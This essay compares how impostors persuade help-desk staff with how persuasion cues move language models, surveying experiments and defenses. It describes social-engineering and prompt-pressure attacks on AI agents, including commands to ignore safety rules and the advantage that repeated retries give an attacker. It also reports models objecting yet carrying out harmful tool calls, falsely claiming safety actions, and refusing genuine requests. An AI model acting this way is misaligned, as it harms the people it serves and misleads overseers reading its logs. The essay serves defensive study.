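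The form of a request may matter more when a model can refuse it. In the 2025 Wharton study, a control prompt with irrelevant praise of humanity got the drug question answered almost every time. *SycoEval-EM* also hints at an effect that doesn't depend on the kind of pressure. Its five tactics got simulated doctors to give in between 35.1 and 39.3 percent of the time, but it had no comparison group of patients who asked without pressure.

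Blandfort and colleagues also found that when models reasoned before answering, emotional appeals and statements of the user's own preference had less effect, but examples of earlier choices had much more. That may be why commitment had the largest lift in the 2026 Wharton study, where all the models reasoned and the test version for commitment gave them an example to follow. Boots' experiment is better evidence that a reminder has an effect of its own, because both versions included the same earlier agreement.

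### A vote about fruit

Most of these tests have right answers, so a model that follows the crowd may be trying to be correct. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, removed that motive. They told each of six models that it was at a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display an apple or a banana. The prompt gave the model a preference for one fruit, then the opinions of colleagues who preferred the other.

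Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot recorded names than when it was secret. Five conformed more when the vote would count in a performance review, and four when they would go on working with the same colleagues. GPT-5.1 barely responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the performance review.

The effect of the named ballot is the best evidence against a purely informational account, because names on a ballot don't reveal which fruit looks better. The prompt's form is also an unlikely explanation, since the two versions of each prompt differed by only a sentence. A learned pattern fits well, because the prompt gave the model a part in a meeting, and in human writing people in meetings tend to go along when their names are on the record. A model could reproduce that pattern without wanting anyone's approval.

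Bito et al. also recorded the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, with and without the sentence about the named ballot, and took the difference. They did the same for a sentence saying that the colleagues had seen the room. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two differences pointed in different directions, and the researchers suggest that normative and informational conformity have separate mechanisms.

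But one sentence was about ballots and the other about wall color and lighting, so their internal traces would probably differ even if conformity worked the same way in both. To rule out subject matter as the explanation, the researchers would need to test several sentences of each kind, on different subjects, and find that the traces grouped by kind of influence. They describe the analysis as unfinished.

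### Surveys of people and surveys of AIs

Meincke and Shapiro said that a survey of people moves a model while a survey of AIs "has no effect". This would be useful evidence if it held generally, because the two prompts differ only in who answered the survey. A model would have learned a great deal from text about following other people and very little about following AIs. But they said this in an interview, without giving figures, and their team's own 2025 results with a crowd of AIs don't fit it.

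In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions after telling them that a group of friends, human experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. The group's answer was right half the time. On reading questions, the models followed nine wrong experts 36.5 percent of the time and nine wrong AIs 16.0 percent of the time. With no group, they answered about 11 percent of the questions wrong, so the AIs had a small effect.

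When a human expert and an AI disagreed, the models that changed their answer to a reading question moved toward the expert 91 percent of the time. When a friend and an AI disagreed, they moved toward the friend 40 percent of the time. The models therefore seem to have responded to expertise, since being human gave friends no advantage over AIs.

The advantage of human advisers may also depend on what other information the prompt includes. When Zhong and colleagues stated how often each adviser was right, the nine models gave human and AI advisers nearly equal weight. One explanation is that the word "expert" serves as a sign of reliability and stops mattering once the prompt states how reliable the adviser is.

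Preferences change between generations as well. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found that models from 2024 rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. Shown the records of both and asked to bet on one, the same models mostly favored the algorithm, even when it had done worse. In January 2026 the researchers repeated the test on newer models, whose ratings were close to neutral and leaned toward the algorithm more often than before. (A separate question is whose writing models prefer. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that they tended to favor text that a model had written.)

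A survey of people isn't a dependable cue either. It was among the cues that backfired most often in the experiments by Blandfort and colleagues. Meincke and Shapiro may well be right about the models and prompts they tried, but their remark is too simple as a general rule. The evidence for appeals to experts is much stronger.

### What staff feel

Explanations of why service staff give in usually start from the worker's situation. She has too many calls to think each one through, so she relies on shortcuts. She feels she owes something to a caller who has been kind. She worries that an annoyed customer will complain, or that a caller claiming to be the finance director is telling the truth and will phone her manager.

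People use others' judgment as a shortcut when they are overloaded or unsure, and Zhong and colleagues found something similar in uncertain models. The parallel is only partial, because a model doesn't face a queue of callers or tire over a long day. Its uncertainty comes from the question and the prompt.

Felt obligation has no known counterpart in language models. Regan's participants had drunk the soda and had to face the man who bought it. A model gets nothing it can use from a gift, and without stored memory it can't remember the favor in the next conversation. The small increases in compliance from reciprocity show that text about a favor can change a reply, but they don't show that the model feels obligated.

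Fear has no known counterpart in language models either, although describing something to fear can still influence them. Bito and colleagues mentioned a performance review to models that faced none, and five models changed their votes. A help-desk worker, by contrast, can fear a complaint that the caller never mentions, because she already knows that her employer counts her calls and that customers rate her.

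The closest thing a model has to customer complaints is its training, in which developers marked down answers that refused too much. This could make it as ready to help as an employee who has often received complaints. However, that readiness would come from past training, and the model risks nothing in the conversation itself.

### Ten tries

Even if a cue had exactly the same effect on a worker and a model, the attacker's prospects would differ. As an invented example, suppose a request succeeds 10 percent of the time without a cue and 20 percent with one, and that each try is independent. The chance that ten tries all fail is 0.9^10, or 35 percent, without the cue and 0.8^10, or 11 percent, with it. At least one of the ten tries therefore succeeds 65 percent of the time without the cue and 89 percent with it.

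A user can often make those ten tries without being noticed by opening a new chat each time, but a caller can't, because a worker who refuses may become suspicious. If one refusal in four led the help desk to flag the account and stop further attempts, a caller making up to ten calls would succeed 30 percent of the time without the cue and 50 percent with it.

The cue's benefit also depends on how many tries a person gets. A caller to a service line who gets one try doubles his chance of success by using the cue. A user of a language model who can try 30 times will succeed 96 percent of the time without the cue and more than 99 percent with it, so the cue mostly saves effort by cutting the average number of tries from ten to five.

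Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the attacker's chances. If a model always grants one request in ten and always refuses the other nine, its average rate is still 10 percent, but repeating a refused request achieves nothing. Models do vary between attempts at the same request, but they refuse some requests however often researchers repeat them. Providers can also watch for accounts that keep asking. And a caller who gets a new password from service staff knows at once whether it works, whereas a user who gets instructions from a model after nine refusals may not know whether they are correct.

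### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could test the information account by varying the cue while keeping the facts fixed. In the sister prompts, both the stranger and the sister could be classmates with the same assignment, confirmed by the same teacher. If most of the 22-point lift disappeared, the cue had worked mainly by giving the model information about who was asking. Researchers could also supply the facts without a person, for example in a course record, and see whether compliance rose as much.

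Researchers could measure the effect of form by applying Hu and Qu's controls to requests that models refuse. They would test a version with no speaker, one with neutral text of the same length, and perhaps one with an opposing cue, such as a sister who advises against answering.

Testing whether models learn their responses to these cues from text would require an experiment on training. A team could train two copies of a small model on stories that differ only in whether the characters defer to a famous expert. If the copies then responded differently to authority, the text would be the cause. Showing whether training on human ratings strengthens the effect would take a comparison of many models before and after that training, not just one.

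Measurements inside a model could go further than Bito and colleagues have. Researchers would look for a pattern of activity that appears with many wordings of the same cue. They would then suppress it and check whether the increase in compliance disappears while the model still answers ordinary questions normally. A pattern that passed this test would be a cause of the compliance and not just a reflection of the prompt's wording.

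Asking the model why it complied is much less useful. Blandfort and colleagues asked models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. When a cue had backfired, the models correctly identified it but denied that it had affected their choice in 78 percent of cases. The models in Hu and Qu's study rarely mentioned the inserted lines when they explained a changed answer, and usually gave reasons drawn from the question itself.

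## What makes staff and models harder to persuade

A help-desk worker can resist an impostor by recognizing the manipulation, by following an instruction to be careful, or by running a check whose result doesn't depend on what the impostor says. Each of these defenses has an equivalent for a language model.

### Noticing the tactic

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published an influential account of how people recognize persuasion. They argued that people learn about persuasion throughout their lives, from salespeople, advertisements and other people's complaints about both, and use this knowledge to interpret what a persuader is doing. Once a shopper realizes that a salesman compliments everyone, she takes his compliment as evidence about him rather than about herself. She may still buy the coat, because people use what they know about persuasion to get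 what they want, which doesn't always mean resisting.

Service staff have a harder task than the shopper, because honest callers also flatter them, hurry them and mention their bosses.

Security training is meant to speed up the learning. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2016), in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, tested such training on 48 researchers at the University of Twente. Four students phoned them, claimed that their computers were sending out spam, and asked them to download and run a program. Some of the researchers had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify all requests.

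| Warning | Employees who followed the instructions |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 26 (46.15%) |
| One week before the call | 1 of 11 (9.09%) |
| Two weeks before the call | 6 of 11 (54.55%) |

The warning seems to have worked for a week and then worn off, much as the warning in the office-keys experiment did. But each group had only 11 people, so one person changes a group's result by nine percentage points. The researchers reported that the one-week group differed significantly from both of the others, but an exact test, which suits groups this small better, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for each comparison, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

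The researchers also counted anyone who couldn't recall the leaflet or card holder as unwarned. They had meant to warn two-thirds of the staff, which is presumably why the unwarned group ended up with more than half of the 48. People who forget a security leaflet within two weeks may be careless about security in general, so moving them could have made the warning look more effective than it was. (The percentages in the university's 2017 news item about Bullée's phone calls don't match these counts.)

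Everyone in the two-week group remembered the material afterward, so those who ran the program hadn't simply forgotten the warning. A worker may pass a quiz on social engineering and still not think of it when a plausible caller offers to fix her computer.

A general warning might fade because it isn't tied to any particular cue. In *Training Users to Recognize Persuasion Techniques in Vishing Calls* (2023), Hashmi, George and colleagues tried teaching students in Lahore to recognize authority specifically. A chatbot played them pairs of scam recordings and asked what the two had in common, such as a claim to an important position, a threat, an insistence that only a superior could decide, or urgency. A comparison group got a lecture on how common scam calls are and on general warning signs.

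Eight days later, a caller posing as a university employee told the students that their fee records were lost and asked for their father's name to restore them. Ten of the 21 who had learned about authority gave it, as did 16 of the 29 in the comparison group. The difference was about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 28 points. Hashmi and colleagues had calculated that they needed 356 participants to detect a small effect, but only 50 answered the call.

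The pilot therefore can't show whether learning to spot authority works better than a general lecture. Neither kind of training reliably protected people. Both groups had listened to a recording of a fake official asking for personal information, yet about half of each group then gave personal information to a fake official. The pilot had no untrained group, so both kinds of training may still have helped somewhat.

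Hashmi and colleagues hoped that recognizing a principle would protect people even when scammers changed their story. They cite an earlier study of telemarketing fraud in which people detected the kinds of call used in their training better than new kinds. Nobody has yet shown that teaching the principle closes this gap.

### When a model notices

Newer models sometimes detect persuasion tactics too, so Meincke and colleagues had to make some of their cues subtler. To apply time pressure, they hid the time limit in a long list of routine data. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that "compliance rates plummet" once a model detects a tactic, but they gave no figures, and the published results don't measure the drop.

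The 16-point lift in the 2026 study is therefore mostly the effect of cues that the models didn't object to.

People also become less susceptible to a tactic once they know it, and persuaders respond by being subtler. Meincke and colleagues expect the same with models, and Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if the problem ever disappeared completely. Detection therefore has a serious weakness, because it protects best against clumsy attackers. An attacker may even improve by practicing on a model, since he can reword a refused request and try again in a new chat.

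Detection can also harm honest people. A model that refuses whenever it detects time pressure will refuse users who really are short of time, just as a help desk that distrusted every hurried caller would mostly turn away real employees.

### Telling a model to be careful

A company that uses a language model can give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, that apply to every conversation. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) tested how much these instructions matter when somebody applies pressure. They gave 30 models the role of an office assistant with 21 ordinary tools, for tasks such as editing records, filtering job applicants and sending messages. They then gave the models 108 requests that were plainly wrong, such as to delete documents before a court could ask for them.

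The researchers made every request in five languages, with no pressure or one of five kinds of pressure, and under two system prompts, for a total of 194,400 trials. The neutral prompt only described the assistant's role and tools. The ethical prompt also told the model to evaluate each request carefully and to refuse anything unethical, illegal or harmful. The researchers counted a violation when another model judged that the tested model had used a tool to do the harmful thing.

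Replacing the ethical prompt with the neutral one raised violations from 2.76 percent to 13.64 percent. The kinds of pressure mattered much less:

| Pressure | Ethical prompt | Lift (points) | Neutral prompt | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35% | | 12.27% | |
| Colleagues all do it | 1.74% | −0.6 | 10.68% | −1.6 |
| Urgency | 2.49% | +0.1 | 14.03% | +1.8 |
| Request from a superior | 3.04% | +0.7 | 14.76% | +2.5 |
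| Small extension of something already approved | 3.14% | +0.8 | 15.02% | +2.8 |
| Somebody has already approved it | 3.79% | +1.4 | 15.10% | +2.8 |

Without any pressure, the ethical prompt lowered violations by about 10 points, more than three times the largest increase from any pressure. In the Mount Sinai study, the short safety reminder also had a larger effect than any pressure.

The instruction lowered the starting rate of violations but didn't make the models immune to pressure. A claim of earlier approval still raised violations by about 60 percent in relative terms under the ethical prompt, compared with about 23 percent under the neutral one.

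Claims of approval had the largest effect under both prompts. This makes some sense, since approval is the only claim on the list that could justify an unusual request, and the models couldn't check it. Saying that all colleagues do the same thing reduced violations, although social proof raised compliance by 19 points in the 2026 Wharton study. Perhaps hearing that other students ask a chemistry question makes it look normal, while hearing that the whole department skips the official procedure makes a request look worse. Bonás and colleagues suggest that models may recognize familiar social engineering patterns, but their experiment can't test this.

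The categories also overlap. The sample sentence for a superior's request calls the request urgent, and the one for urgency says there is no time for the normal process. The differences between the kinds of pressure are small enough that such wording could account for some of them.

Most of the violations came from a few models. Three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models broke the rules in 33 to 46 percent of their trials. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never broke them in 6,480 trials each, and GPT-5 mini did only three times. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini were two of the three models that Meincke and colleagues persuaded in 2026. The results are compatible because Meincke and colleagues chose borderline requests and Bonás and colleagues chose clearly harmful ones.

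A model can also get a perfect record by doing very little. The researchers gave each model 110 legitimate tasks that needed the same kinds of tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all of them, GPT-5.4 completed 87, and Haiku 4.5 completed 61. These figures combine results from the two system prompts, so they don't show how many legitimate tasks the models failed to complete because of the ethical instruction.

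The instruction also worked better in some languages than others. With the ethical prompt, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B committed violations in 1.23 percent of English trials and 40.22 percent of Hindi ones, so a company that tested its assistant only in English would have missed the problem.

### Refusing in words only

Some models objected to a request and carried it out anyway, which Bonás and colleagues call the "say-do gap". In 8.57 percent of the 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call, the model took a harmful action and also refused or raised an ethical objection. In one case, a Qwen model tried to pay a bribe while warning that bribery is prohibited.

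The researchers replayed these calls in a simulated company, and 69 percent of them changed something, so the objection often made no practical difference. The 8.57 percent figure is uncertain. One researcher checked 83 Portuguese cases by hand and agreed with 14 of the judge's 21 say-do labels. Adjusting for the judge's errors gives an estimate of 12.9 percent, with a range from about 5 to 24 percent.

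A supervisor who reads only the assistant's replies would count such a case as a successful refusal. A help desk supervisor could make the same mistake after hearing a recording of a worker telling a caller that resets require identification, if the worker then reset the password anyway.

Shorter instructions help as well. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, researchers gave four models people's instructions to cheat as much as possible when reporting die rolls. Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time and the other three 98 percent. Adding a general appeal to fairness, a reminder that misreporting is dishonest, or an outright ban reduced compliance overall. But these requests to cheat were open, while a con artist's request looks legitimate.

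### The developers' written rules

Developers also write general rules for their models, and some of these cover claims of authority and urgency. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers or users, and that each has an authority level, based on its source, that decides which one applies when they conflict. Claiming to be a chief executive therefore doesn't raise the authority of a user's instructions.

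The Model Spec also tells the model not to let a lower-authority message change how it interprets higher-authority rules. This applies to commands to ignore earlier instructions, to clever arguments, and to urgent moral pleas, such as a claim that people will die unless the model complies.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to treat appeals to special authority or urgency with skepticism. If another AI agent passes on an approval that it has no power to give, Claude should treat it only as a report that someone approved, and check important approvals against other information. Boots' coordinator agent needed this rule when a misleading agent told it that a release had already been approved.

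Under the constitution, Claude should also be warier of claims that would loosen its behavior than of claims that would make it more careful. This is sensible because wrongly trusting a request for extra caution does little harm.

These rules are close to what a good help desk tells its staff, and they have the same weakness because somebody still has to apply them in the conversation. Zvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* discusses claims of authority. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that its production models don't yet fully reflect it. No experiment has isolated the effect of either set of rules. Haiku 4.5's clean record with Bonás and colleagues can't be due to the constitution, because Anthropic released that model in 2025, before publishing the document.

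### Agents facing simulated con artists

The most realistic test so far is *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026), which gave models the job of a personal assistant that could send messages, make calls, look up passwords and transfer money. Another model, GPT-5.4, played a con artist who could only send messages and used a false identity, such as the owner's mother with a medical emergency. An attack succeeded if the assistant transferred money or gave away login details.

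Success rates for the 160 attacks in Chinese ranged from 16.9 percent against GPT-6 to 84.3 percent against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For the 160 attacks in English, they ranged from 38.8 to 94.4 percent across the ten models tested, which didn't include GPT-6.

The standard instructions already told every assistant to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel before acting, but the assistants mostly didn't. In Chinese, they checked about 14.5 percent of the claims they could have checked, and no model without extra instructions or training reached a third.

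Models that checked more often weren't consistently safer, either. DeepSeek-v4 checked most often, 31.6 percent of the time, and still fell for 75 percent of the attacks. GPT-6 checked 13.8 percent of the time and fell for the fewest. The researchers think GPT-6 resisted through general caution.

They then added five security rules to the instructions of two models. The rules required the assistant to verify the identity of anyone asking for a transfer and to put verification before urgency. The researchers also trained a version of Qwen3-8B on simulated attacks, rewarding it for checking claims and for completing genuine requests. To see what the protections cost, they gave each model 40 genuine requests per language. The Chinese results were:

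| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine requests completed | Completed after a check | Genuine requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with security rules | 0.6% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 100% | 10.0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 with security rules | 36.9% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 38.8% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 5.0% |

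With the rules, only one attack in 160 succeeded against GPT-5.4, but the model completed just 11 of the 40 genuine requests, too few for a useful assistant. The rules aren't the main cause, since GPT-5.4 completed the same number without them. For GLM-5, the rules lowered the attack success rate by 25 points and the completion rate for genuine requests by 10 points. That is a better tradeoff, although more than a third of the attacks still worked.

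The trained Qwen3-8B did about as well as GLM-5 with the rules. Its training resembles drilling staff in a procedure more than teaching them to spot tactics, because the reward depended mostly on what the model did. The result may overstate how well the training works, since GPT-5.4 played the con artist in both the training and the test, and a different attacker might find other weaknesses.

The assistants also claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as calling the police. With the security rules, the number of these claims rose from 187 to 221 for GLM-5 and fell from 64 to 52 for GPT-5.4. The researchers treat these claims as false safety. Some could be bluffs meant to scare off the con artist, which a person might also try, but they would still mislead an owner who reads the log.

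Many attacks began with a small sum, such as money for parking, and worked up to thousands. This looks like foot-in-the-door, and the researchers observe that the assistants judged each payment separately without adding them up. When language models wrote the attack plans, they tended to ask for a large sum immediately. Their best plans succeeded 31.3 percent of the time against Qwen3-8B, compared with 84.3 percent for the human-written plans. The model-written plans had other faults, such as mentioning things that weren't in the owner's records, so the size of the first request doesn't explain the whole gap.

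The same study measures the backfire that Meincke and Shapiro described without figures. In a second round, the con artist also inserted blunt commands telling the assistant to ignore its safety rules. In Chinese, this cut the success rate against Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 35.0 to 15.6 percent, presumably because the commands gave the con artist away. But it raised the rate against eight of the 11 models, including GPT-5.4, where the rate went from 18.1 to 68.8 percent.

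### Checks that talk can't change

The con artist succeeded much more often when the assistants could no longer reach anyone to confirm the story. In those tasks, the con artist also knew much more about the owner and made a longer series of requests, so any of the three changes could have caused the rise. The design therefore doesn't quite support the researchers' conclusion that being able to verify is the primary defense.

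In the hardest tasks, the attacker's accomplices answered when the assistant tried to check. In one of these tasks, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five of the people or services it could ask, got a false confirmation from each, and sent $6,550 in six payments. It checked as a careful person should, but the answers made it more confident in a lie. A check protects only if the attacker can't control the answer. The phone carriers' question about recent calls failed for a similar reason, since an outsider could arrange to know the answer.

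Even a good check fails when the person or model skips it. The assistants in this study could transfer money without verifying anything, and the Tracfone workers could swap a SIM card without authenticating the caller. A stronger design makes the check mandatory. Software can block a password reset until the employee has confirmed the request from a device on file, or, as in Boots' experiment, a separate program can block any release that the permission record doesn't cover.

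Such a check works for both staff and models for the same reason. Authority, flattery and deadlines influence whoever is making the decision, but they don't change the number on file that the system calls. Even a worker or model that believes the impostor completely can't help him, whether the worker was afraid of a director or the model was continuing a pattern from its training text.

An impostor who persuades a worker to change the phone number on file will receive the next verification call himself. Changes to the record therefore need at least as much protection as the password does.

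Hard checks also turn away genuine people, often those who most need help. An employee who loses her phone may be locked out, and she can't answer a call to the number on file. The help desk needs another way to verify her, such as an in-person visit or a manager who confirms her identity through a channel the help desk already trusts.

Suppose that a help desk gets 1,000 genuine reset requests a month, 40 of them from people who have lost their phones, and ten more from impostors. If the check stops all ten impostors, it also delays the 40 employees without phones. If the help desk avoids those delays by accepting a convincing story instead, the impostors will all claim to have lost their phones, and the check will give almost no protection. Most of the burden of a strict check comes from keeping the alternative route equally strict.

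An identity check doesn't help when a request is objectionable whoever makes it, as the Wharton drug requests were. The nearest equivalent is a separate filter that examines only the model's answer, so mentions of a famous scientist or a sister in the request can't influence it. The filter will also block that answer when a chemistry teacher has a good reason to ask.
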